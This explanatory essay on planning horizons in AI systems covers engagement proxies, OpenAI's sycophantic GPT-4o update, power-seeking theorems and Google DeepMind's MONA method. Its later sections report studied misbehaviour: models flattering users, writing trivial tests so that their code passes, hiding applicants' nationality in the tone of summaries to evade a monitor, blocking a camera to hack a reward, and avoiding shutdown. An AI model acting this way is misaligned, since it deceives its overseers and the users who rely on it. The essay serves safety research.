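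*A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (Meta, 2025) describes a later system that lowers the ranking of notifications that repeat the same kind of content or author. It significantly reduced the daily volume, and people clicked on a larger share of the notifications they received. This is weaker evidence, because removing the least interesting notifications raises that share even if nobody's habits change. Stable engagement is a better sign, but it shows only that the removed notifications had brought little benefit. A longer experiment would be needed to test whether people come to trust the remaining ones more.

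### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

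OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it wrote that the update had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after a reply. A user who presses a button straight away is judging how the answer feels, before finding out whether the advice was any good.

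The other causes in the second account have little to do with horizons. The update also included newer data and changes to how the model remembers earlier conversations. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. But OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards, and it believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not say how much each cause contributed.

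OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because of the positive results from users.

A longer A/B test might not have helped. The sycophancy became obvious within two days of the full launch, but the test had no measure that would have revealed it. One of its measures favoured the sycophantic version. Four employees quoted in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* said that users in the test were more likely to return to that version daily.

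OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned trials with volunteers before some releases, and committed to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results are good. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. By October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, the company said that GPT-5 had reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. OpenAI's accounts don't separate the effect of the longer-term measures from that of the direct tests for sycophancy.

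### Learning about 60 days without waiting 60 days

Measuring long-term satisfaction directly is slow. Spotify faced this problem when it wanted to recommend podcasts that people would still be listening to two months later. It ranked each show by the probability that a user would try it, multiplied by the number of days in the next 60 on which someone who tried it was likely to listen. But the system estimated the number of days only from people who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier. For newer shows, it used a fixed default.

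In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) replaced the default with an estimate that changes every day. Their model learns from older shows how listening on each day relates to listening on other days. When a new show comes out, the model combines these patterns with what the show's first listeners have done so far. Its predictions were already fairly accurate after ten days of data.

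Spotify compared the two systems in a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users. For recently released shows, the new system raised listening days per recommendation by more than 50%. Across all shows on the tested part of the home page, the increase was 7%, and listening time rose by over 10%. Users tried slightly fewer shows per recommendation overall, so Spotify would have judged the new system a little worse if it had counted only first listens.

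Both systems in this test pursued the same 60-day goal, so the gains come from learning faster, not from looking further ahead. Zhang and colleagues compared different goals in simulations with real listening data from 200 shows. One algorithm considered only whether a listener came back the next day, and it kept recommending the wrong shows however much data it collected. A next-day return may be weak evidence about a show that publishes once a week.

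The early data helped only because the model used data from older shows to interpret them. When Zhang and colleagues removed that information, the algorithm did about as badly as one that waited the full 60 days. The system could therefore be wrong for a while about a new kind of show if people listened to it in a different pattern.

### When the proxy is wrong

A proxy is a quantity that a company can measure now and uses in place of the one it cares about. Even if a proxy predicts long-term value well across users, increasing it may not increase that value. Suppose people who open an app on five days of their first week later make ten more visits than those who open it on four. The company might conclude that each extra day leads to ten more visits, and send more notifications. But if the difference arises only because keen users visit more both early and late, the extra day adds no later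 visits, and the notifications may drive some people away.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal in Meta's chat assistant that was available immediately and related to long-term satisfaction. They chose the heart that users can attach to a reply. Users whose first-day share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

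They tested three versions of the assistant on at least a million prompts each:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average reply to have one, so the assistant learned to say goodbye. With the highest weight, it sometimes did so turn after turn while the user was still typing. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

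The gain in hearts is weak evidence about whether people will stay. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so a 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. If the retention analysis also measures hearts as a share of replies, this increase would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%, even if we generously assume that hearts cause people to stay. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the reply also scores well for helpfulness. They also suggest using retention or trust as signals in future, though they found that very long-term signals can be much harder to predict.

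Predicting retention also requires a proxy. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) defines the goal of a recommender for Pins, the images on Pinterest, as whether a user returns within a set time. The system is trained to predict something that happens sooner, the chain of further activity that starts when the user opens an image. The reward is zero if the user doesn't open the image, even if a glance at it gave them the idea they wanted, which may be a good reason to come back.

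Even a perfect forecast of retention would not show whether returning is good for the user. OpenAI tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but the version it withdrew in April 2025 also did better on daily returns. People may return to an assistant because it helps them or because they have come to depend on its approval, and a system trained to bring them back could learn to encourage that dependence. When OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o altogether in February 2026, about 0.1% of users still chose it every day, and Fortune (2026) reported that many of them protested, partly because they found its successor cold. By October, OpenAI faced at least 13 lawsuits over harm that GPT-4o had allegedly caused.

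A company can check a proxy by keeping some users on an old version for months and comparing the outcome with the proxy's prediction. This is difficult for a product that changes quickly. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If users adapt with a time constant of 60 days, only about 70% of one update's effect on their habits would appear before the next one arrived.

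## When an agent's behaviour has a different horizon from its objective

An AI system that collects stamps might get a reward each evening equal to the number of stamps it collected that day. The next day's stamps add nothing to that reward, so its objective has a planning horizon of one day. The system may still learn to do things whose benefits come only weeks later, because training only makes some behaviour more likely, depending on the results, and does not install an objective in the system. *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and warns that the first does not guarantee the second.

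An agent's behaviour can also have a shorter horizon than its objective. For example, an agent told to maximise a company's cash after 500 days may bankrupt it within a few months.

### Selecting for later results

Suppose the stamp collector can spend an hour a day writing to other collectors. This reduces the day's haul from 20 stamps to 18, but each day's letters bring in 5 more stamps a week later. Training on daily rewards discourages the letters. Suppose engineers also train 100 of these agents side by side, and every 50 days they replace the worst half with copies of the best half. An agent that writes every day has 1,115 stamps after 50 days instead of 1,000, so this outer loop favours the letters even though the inner loop of daily rewards discourages them.

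Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether such an outer loop changes behaviour in practice. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning algorithm changes the data it will face later. For example, a news site's recommender could make clicks easier to predict by driving away the readers it predicts badly. If the recommender learns only from the current click, the incentive to do this stays hidden, meaning the recommender behaves as if the incentive did not exist.

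In their main test, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the present reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent should cooperate if its discount factor γ is above 0.5 and defect if it is myopic. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so an agent passed the test if it mostly defected. Agents almost always passed when they learned with a simple algorithm that reinforces each action according to the reward at that step.

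The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The rewards stayed the same, but many agents now cooperated, especially with large populations and short intervals.

Cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every step, which is surprising because selection over a single step does not reward later results. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a correlation explains this. An agent that usually cooperates probably cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to get 0, while a habitual defector tends to get −0.5. Selection on single rewards therefore favours the cooperator, although either agent earns more at any given step by defecting than by cooperating.

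Two further experiments separated this effect from the effect of a longer horizon. An outer loop that maximised the total reward over several steps also produced cooperation, but only when the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, sometimes produced cooperation with γ = 0 and no outer loop.

The agent in the Q-learning experiment could not observe its previous move, so its estimate of each action's value combined rewards from both rows of the table. While it mostly cooperated, its occasional random defections earned 0.5, until defection looked better and the agent switched. From the second defection onward it earned −0.5, so the estimate for defection soon fell and the agent switched back. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, which gives an average reward of −0.1 to −0.05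 a step, compared with almost −0.5 for steady defection.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a system that only makes predictions, in this case of two random numbers that each average zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for the first number adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but makes the second perfectly predictable at the next step. Ordinary training led to predictions near zero, while population-based training with many learners often led to predictions above 0.5 for the first number.

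The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step. An agent that cooperates then raises the reward of the next agent to arrive in that copy, which competes with it for selection. In both tests, swapping reduced the behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 agents with selection after every step, where cooperation still reached up to 20%.

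### From a simulated news site to language models

Context swapping did not work well in the most realistic of these experiments, a simulated news site. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender chooses which type of article to put at the top, and the reader clicks on something. Seeing a topic at the top makes readers of that type more interested in it. How much the top article interests them also affects how often they visit. The recommender's only measure of success is how accurately it predicts clicks.

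With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but the readership and its interests also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader had typically taken over the site. Faster learning could explain part of the difference, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those with population-based training changed their readers less than ordinary recommenders did when accuracy was below 60%, but more when it was above 60%. The experiment cannot show how often this happens on real sites, because its designers built the influence on readers into the simulation.

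These learners were tiny, and the agent in the prisoner's dilemma had only one adjustable number, its tendency to defect. Later experiments with language models found a related problem that needs no outer training loop. In *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues studied models that receive feedback on their effects while people are using them. A model that writes a company's posts might see which ones got the most reactions and use that to write the next ones. It tries to improve only the next post each time, but over many rounds the posts could become more and more provocative and change who follows the company. Pan and colleagues report that neither prompting nor larger models solve the problem. They studied feedback during use, so their result does not show whether selection during training would make a language model sacrifice reward now for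 more later.

*AI Mistake Seeding* describes how that might happen. If graders score a corrected mistake higher than an answer that was right the first time, a model may learn to correct its mistakes, but ordinary training gives it no reward for making them. If developers instead train many models in several stages and discard the lowest-scoring ones after each stage, they could end up keeping the models that make mistakes and then correct them.

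An agent that can reason about itself might exploit the correlation from the prisoner's dilemma without any selection. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives an example in which pressing a button earns an agent +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it. But if the agent believes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does, then pressing is evidence that the predecessor pressed too, for a total of −9 in this episode, while refraining points to a total of 0. The agent may therefore refrain, even though it cares only about the present episode and cannot change the past. A comment on the article argues that standard reinforcement learning discourages such reasoning. Pressing earns 1 more whatever the predecessor did, so training reinforces it. Selecting among whole policies could instead encourage the reasoning that leads an agent to refrain.

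### Predictions that change what they predict

An agent can have a reason to cause lasting harm even if its entire reward comes from one forecast. For example, a widely trusted AI system might forecast whether a bank will fail this month. If it announces a 2% chance, customers stay calm and the probability of failure is 2%. If it announces 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the probability is 99%.

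Both forecasts are accurate, but the second scores better. When a forecast p matches the true probability, its expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.0196 for the first forecast and 0.0099 for the second. A system that minimises the error of each forecast separately therefore does better by announcing the failure and thereby causing it. The bank's failure is permanent, even though the system's objective covers only one month.

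Whether a system learns this depends on how it is trained. Forecasts do not change old records, so a system that learns only from those records gains nothing by announcing failures. A system that adjusts its forecast towards the failure rate it observes would stay at 2% if it started there. The risk is greatest when training tries different public forecasts and reinforces the ones with the best scores.

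*How LLMs are and are not myopic* places the pretraining of language models on the safer side. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that already exists, so it cannot make the rest of the text easier to predict by choosing a particular token now. The article calls this property consequence-blindness. It holds only partly when the training text includes text written by language models, because a model's output can then affect what it or its successors later have to predict. It is unclear how this affects their behaviour.

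### Imitating people who plan ahead

A consequence-blind model can still act in ways that serve long-term goals if it has learned from people who pursue them. Suppose a model learns to predict the next move in games between chess grandmasters, with each prediction scored separately. When a grandmaster gives up a knight for an attack that wins twenty moves later, an accurate model has to predict the sacrifice. If the model then plays the moves it predicts, it will give up the knight too, although its training never rewarded it for winning.

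A model that imitates a stamp dealer would turn down a dishonest sale today if the dealer would do so to protect a reputation built over decades. How far ahead such a model acts depends on the people it imitates, so it can also pick up their short-sightedness. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a model predicting people who seek power will produce actions that seek power for the simulated person, not for the model itself. That distinction helps identify the model's own objective, but it offers less protection if somebody connects the model to a bank account and carries out the actions.

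### Rewards that already contain the future

A supervisor can also include long-term effects in a one-day reward. Suppose the stamp collector's owner scores each day's work by the number of stamps it seems likely to bring in eventually. The collector can gather 10 stamps today, or gather 4 and place an advertisement that the owner expects to bring in 20 over the next month. The owner scores the first option at 10 and the second at 24. A collector with γ = 0 chooses the second, because today's reward already includes the stamps expected over the next month.

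The owner's estimate works like the terminal value of a one-step planner. MONA, a training method meant to make agents safer, uses this deliberately, but it often happens unintentionally. A manager who rates a programmer's new feature by how many customers it will attract is estimating its effects over months, and an AI system rated the same way has reason to predict those effects too.

The horizon and quality of the agent's behaviour then depend on the supervisor's estimate. If the owner wrongly believes that advertisements work, the collector will keep placing them, because it gets the 24 points on the day it places each one and loses nothing when the stamps fail to arrive.

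### Testing language models for non-myopic behaviour

In October 2022 Murphy and Megan entered a test of language models in a research competition. Each prompt told a model to choose at random between two answers labelled A and B, one toxic and the other helpful. Murphy and Megan measured only the probability of the label, which is harmless in itself. They reasoned that a model that avoided the toxic answer's label must be anticipating the text that would follow.

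Across 1,088 such prompts, three of the four InstructGPT models tested clearly favoured the helpful answer's label. InstructGPT models are versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with further training to follow instructions. The original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference, and the InstructGPT models also showed almost none when both answers were toxic or both were helpful.

Murphy and Megan later realised that a myopic model could produce the same result. The label A stands next to toxic text in the prompt, so a model might avoid the label by association without predicting anything beyond the next token. They also learned that OpenAI had trained most of these models to imitate human demonstrations and top-rated model outputs, rather than using reinforcement learning from human feedback as they had assumed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards whole answers, which gives a model a reason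 to choose each token with later ones in mind.

A planned follow-up would compare prompts where the label alone is a complete answer with prompts where the model must then repeat the toxic text. If a model avoids the label more strongly when it has to repeat the text, it seems to take the later text into account.

Critics reply that plain next-token prediction can produce the same behaviour. A model continuing a conversation with an AI that never says anything offensive will also avoid a label that offensive text would naturally follow. They argue that the same behaviour cannot count as myopic when it comes from a prompt and non-myopic when it comes from training. Defenders answer that the origin matters, because training on whole answers creates an incentive to look ahead that next-token training lacks. But this defence relies on evidence about the training, when the test was supposed to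 provide evidence about the model.

Part of the dispute is about words. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes between thinking about the future, valuing it and taking the consequences of one's own actions into account. Predicting a chess move requires thinking ahead even if the model is scored only on that prediction. Pretraining also gives some value to later predictions, because a transformer, the usual design for language models, can reuse earlier calculations. For example, when a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it already retrieves facts such as the tower's location, which do not help it predict the next word, "is". In informal experiments described in the article, blocking the training signal for such preparation made little difference to models with 117 million parameters but did more harm to larger ones, up to 1.5 billion. A model can prepare in this way without trying to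 make the text itself more predictable.

A better test would require a model to give something up now for a later gain, as in the prisoner's dilemma of Krueger and colleagues. Explaining the game in a prompt would be inconclusive, since a model might cooperate only because it is imitating a sensible player. Training the model on the game with one-step rewards would be more informative, though a capable model might recognise a well-known test.

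The same behaviour can have different motives. OpenAI's alignment research blog describes models that work out what their grader rewards and act accordingly. Such a model may seek the grader's approval as an end in itself, which is compatible with a horizon of one episode, or as a way to avoid modification and keep its influence for later, which requires a longer horizon. As long as approval serves both aims equally well, the model's answers may not reveal which aim it has.

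### Long-run goals and short-sighted management

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave language models an explicitly long-run goal. Each model ran a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers, and its score was the company's cash at the end. The models wrote programs that called 34 tools to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large customers.

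Many of these decisions cost money at once and pay off weeks later, if at all. The models could not observe how satisfied customers were, so they had to infer it from cancellations, support requests and social media. A strategy that worked in the first months might also not work later, because of competitors and changing tastes.

Sixteen models played three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models ever finished with more money than they started with:

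| Agent | Bankruptcies | Final cash in best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $75,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,000 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | bankrupt by day 59 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | – | $15.8 million |

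The program in the last row did no planning, yet it beat every model. It kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use. But Chen and colleagues had searched through many versions of these rules and reported the best one. The search was an outer loop that selected for cash after 500 days, so the rules could serve a long-run goal even though the program did not plan. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, which had to work out a strategy while running the company.

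Some successful runs look short-sighted. GPT-5.6 Sol gained customers quickly in its best run, then let their number fall to zero by day 420. This can be sensible with a fixed deadline, because payments after day 500 add nothing to the score. Claude Opus 4.8 had lost all its customers by the middle of its best run, which is harder to justify with so much time left. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week and was still revising its plans late in the run.

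Chen and colleagues also ran the simulation for only 50 days, and no model they tested finished with more cash than it started with. If a lack of foresight were the only problem, the models should have done well at the shorter task, so they evidently had other weaknesses, such as misreading noisy data or coordinating their decisions badly. Foresight may still matter, though, since 50 days may be too short for a new company to earn back what it spends on finding customers. We therefore can't tell from the failures at both lengths how much of the failure at 500 days is due to the horizon.

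The software around a model also made a large difference. In the main experiment, it cleared the model's history at the start of each simulated week and kept only the instructions and a file of notes that the model could edit. A model that forgot its strategy might therefore have just taken poor notes. Chen and colleagues also ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two programs built mainly for software engineering. Both models took fewer actions per simulated day and earned less, even though the goal and deadline were the same.

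Another business simulation gives more direct evidence of short-sightedness because it records how a player divides money between the present and the future. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 language models manage a battery company for eight periods. The models split a research budget between an established technology, which brought in about 80% of initial revenue, and a new one. The score combined total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue at the end.

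Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the average of 249 business students, with OpenAI's o3-mini in first place. Newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below the students. Allen and McDonald attribute part of the decline to a bias towards the established business at the expense of future growth. The newer models made high profits but earned less from the new technology. That could be a failure of foresight, but one would also expect it from a model whose goal was total profit over the eight periods, because growth that pays off after the last period adds nothing to that total.

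## The argument for giving AI agents short horizons

Some AI alignment researchers want to give capable agents short horizons on purpose. Their argument has four premises:

1. The plans that people fear most, such as gaining power or deceiving overseers, pay off late.
2. An agent that gives late payoffs no weight will not pursue such plans.
3. A trained agent has the horizon that its designers gave it.
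4. Useful long-run behaviour can come from an overseer's judgement instead of the agent's own planning.

If all four premises hold, an agent could do good work on a long project without having any reason to seize control of the computers it runs on. The third premise can fail, because selection among agents and imitation of people who plan ahead can both produce far-sighted behaviour under a one-step objective. The other three premises also have problems.

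### Power-seeking and the discount factor

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or stay on. If it stays on, it passes through one intermediate state and then settles in whichever of nine further states it likes best. The reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, which the agent gets at every step it spends there. Let S be the reward for being off, C the reward for the intermediate state, and M the highest of the nine other rewards. Switching off is the best choice if

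S > (1−γ)·C + γ·M

On average C is 0.5 and M is 0.9, so the agent switches itself off with probability 0.5 − 0.4γ. This probability is 50% for a myopic agent (γ = 0), 30% for an agent with γ = 0.5, and 14% for one with γ = 0.9.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove general results of this kind. They define the power of a state s as

(1−γ)/γ · E[ V(s) − R(s) ]

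where R(s) is the reward for being in s now, V(s) is the highest possible return from s, and E averages over reward functions. In the example, the off state has a power of 0.5 and the intermediate state 0.9, whatever γ is. The discount factor only changes how often an optimal agent chooses the more powerful state.

Turner and colleagues define what agents "tend" to do by taking any reward function, shuffling its values among the states in every possible way, and counting the shuffles for which each action is optimal. They prove that for every γ, under some further conditions, if the options after one action include an exact copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many shuffles as the second. The copy has to match step by step, so the theorem doesn't apply to the example, where the agent can be off after one step but needs two to reach any of the nine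 other states.

Turner and colleagues' broadest theorem applies to agents that maximise long-run average reward, which corresponds to γ approaching 1. The route to a state doesn't matter to these agents, so the theorem covers many more environments. It implies that they avoid shutdown for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

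These results partly support the claim that the benefits of power come late. In the example, the agent has no preference for staying on at γ = 0, but it has one at any γ above 0, and that preference grows steadily as γ increases.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that the theorems reveal much about danger. Avoiding shutdown falls far short of permanently disempowering humanity, and an agent could also use power in this sense to help people. The tendency might also be easy to remove. If designers replaced the off state with a large network of harmless states where the agent could only count sheep, the same counting argument would imply that most agents would seek out those states. Finally, Thorstad objects that counting shuffled reward functions reveals little about how any particular agent will behave.

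If Thorstad is right, the theorems also give only weak support to the premise that a shorter horizon makes an agent safer. That premise then depends on the more ordinary observation that gaining power usually takes time.

### Plans that pay off quickly

A more capable agent may need much less time to tamper with its reward system. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step but could stop working for a while to tamper, which would double its reward from then on. This is the same choice as waiting for a doubled income. If a more capable agent can finish tampering in 10 steps instead of 100, it needs only about a tenth of the effective horizon for the tampering to be worthwhile.

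Discounting gives little protection against plans with very large rewards. If the ten-step tampering multiplied the reward by 1,000 instead of 2, an agent with an effective horizon of just over two steps would do it. An undiscounted window of ten steps excludes this plan however large the reward, but not once the agent can complete it in nine.

The safe horizon depends on how fast the agent can act, which its designers have to estimate in advance. A one-day horizon may restrain a system that needs weeks to break into a server, but not one that needs minutes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that greedier optimal policies might gather short-term power while far-sighted ones gather long-term power.

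### Holtman's short-time-horizon agent

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gives a formal design for an agent that plans only N steps ahead but acts forever. The design separates the world the agent acts in from the world it plans in.

In the first, which Holtman calls the learning world, the agent keeps a record o of every state, action and next state it has observed. A learning system turns this record into a predictor L, which estimates how likely each next state is after a given state and action. The planning world is a model inside the agent. It starts from the real present state s, changes as L predicts, and lasts only N steps. The agent computes the policy π* that maximises

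E[ R₀ + γR₁ + … + γ^(N−1)·R_(N−1) ]

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards in the planning world. It then takes the action π*(s) in the real world, adds the result to its record and builds a new planning world. Holtman calls this planning world counterfactual because it is deliberately inaccurate, since the real world continues after N steps. In the terms of control engineering, the agent has a receding horizon and no terminal value.

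Holtman lists three safety benefits:

- The agent never starts a plan to build capabilities that would pay off only after more than N steps, so people can more easily foresee what its actions will lead to.
- Mistakes in the reward function about the far future have no immediate effect on safety.
- If people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

The first benefit is weaker than it looks, because an agent that replans can postpone a payoff forever. Suppose an agent gets reward only for buying stamps, does not discount future reward, and can invest its money so that it doubles every 20 days. With a 30-day window, its best plan is to invest for 29 days and spend everything on the last. But it carries out only the first day of each plan before making a new one, so it invests every day. After a year it has about 300,000 times its original money and no stamps. None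 of its plans covered more than 30 days, and a two-day window would have led to the same result.

A myopic agent would spend the money on stamps today, and an agent with a fixed 30-day deadline would spend it on day 30. So a short receding horizon can be much worse at preventing an agent from accumulating resources than a one-step horizon or a deadline after which the agent stops.

### Harm that arrives late

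An agent that ignores late payoffs also ignores late harm. The controllers that let the water tanks drift out of balance were not seeking power, and neither was the whaling company that hunted its stock to extinction because it discounted future catches.

People usually want AI systems to care about harm in the distant future. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for help building a bomb. The chatbot's developer wants it to refuse even if the bomb would not go off for a decade. People also would not accept an AI system that completes a short task in a way that poisons the drinking water a century later. Training a model to be harmless may therefore already push it towards caring about the distant future.

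The best horizon depends on how good the agent's goals are. If the goals match what people want, shortening the horizon only makes the agent worse, because the agent will sacrifice the future for small gains now. If the goals are badly wrong, a short enough horizon can limit the damage. Designers considering short horizons usually don't know which case they face, so they need some other way to make the agent account for delayed harm.

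### Approval as a terminal value

In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take the action their overseer would rate most highly instead of the one they predict will have the best consequences. If the overseer rates an action poorly because it would cause harm in ten years, the agent avoids it, even if the agent's own objective covers only the present step.

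The rating is a terminal value, like the stamp owner's estimate of future stamps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves two results about agents that maximise the sum of immediate reward and approval. If the approval equals the value of the next state under the optimal policy, it is an exact terminal value, so the agent acts optimally over the full horizon. If the approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state, because it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards.

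Suppose an expert driver always takes the same route home from any given junction, and the agent knows how long the expert would take from each one. If the agent adds this time to the time needed to drive the next road, it can find a shortcut that uses one road the expert never takes. But it will miss a shortcut that uses two such roads in a row if the expert would take a long time to get home from the junction between them.

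For the same reason, the agent cannot learn a harmful trick that requires two steps if the first step looks useless to the overseer. A perfect rating would remove this protection, because the agent would then behave exactly like a far-sighted one and carry out any harmful plan that the reward function favours. The method adds safety only where the overseer's estimate differs from what unlimited planning would find, and it can also lose performance there. The agent will also overlook any late harm that the overseer overlooks.

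### MONA's training rule and experiments

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by doing something the designer did not want. In the multi-step kind, the high reward depends on at least two steps, each of which is necessary but not enough alone.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its return. MONA trains it to choose the action a in state s that maximises

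r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing what the action leads to. Training then reinforces each action according to its own score, and later rewards have no effect on it.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the present state, reward and approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading its overseer about the present action.

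The experiments tested the method in three environments. Two of them used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in two-step tasks. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also reinforced the first.

In the programming task, the model writes ten tests for a small Python problem, then writes code to solve it. Another model scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. The code's score depends mainly on how many of those tests it passes. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on hidden, high-quality tests. The setup was somewhat artificial because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something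 to improve.

In the loan task, the model summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application based only on the summary. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time.

The ordinary model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a teacher's finances favourably when the applicant was Welsh, but expressed doubts about the same finances when the applicant was English. Its decisions scored higher than is possible without using the nationality, and its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the same change made little difference to its score.

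In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the ordinary model was rewarded for mentioning nationality openly. It still encoded nationality in the tone, which suggests that the monitor had not taught it to hide the information. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent can push two boxes into a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, and the episode ends when a camera sees a box go in. The designers want the agent to deliver one box, but if it first blocks the camera with a box, it can deliver both and get almost twice the reward. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent delivered one box.

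The approval in this environment came from the value function of a policy that never blocks the camera. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, because planning further ahead reduced the effect of the bad estimates. But with longer horizons, the agent more often learned to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without reward hacking. The designer of a real system would have difficulty finding that horizon, since MONA is meant for cases where people cannot detect the hacking.

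A longer horizon does not always raise the reward. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example where a one-step agent gets a return of 91 and a two-step agent gets −91, because the better short-term choice happens to lead to the better outcome.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer determines its approval. In a variant of the loan task, training was still myopic, but the approval for each summary depended on outcomes. A fixed copy of the model completed the task after each summary, and the quality of its decision became the approval. The reward hacking returned because the agent could hide the nationality in a way that influenced the fixed copy.

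Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways for the overseer to judge actions. The safest is to approve only actions that would help the overseer finish the task personally. Because this is also the most restrictive, they usually prefer that the overseer predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, but the traders might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack. If the overseer waits for the real outcome and calculates the approval from that, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

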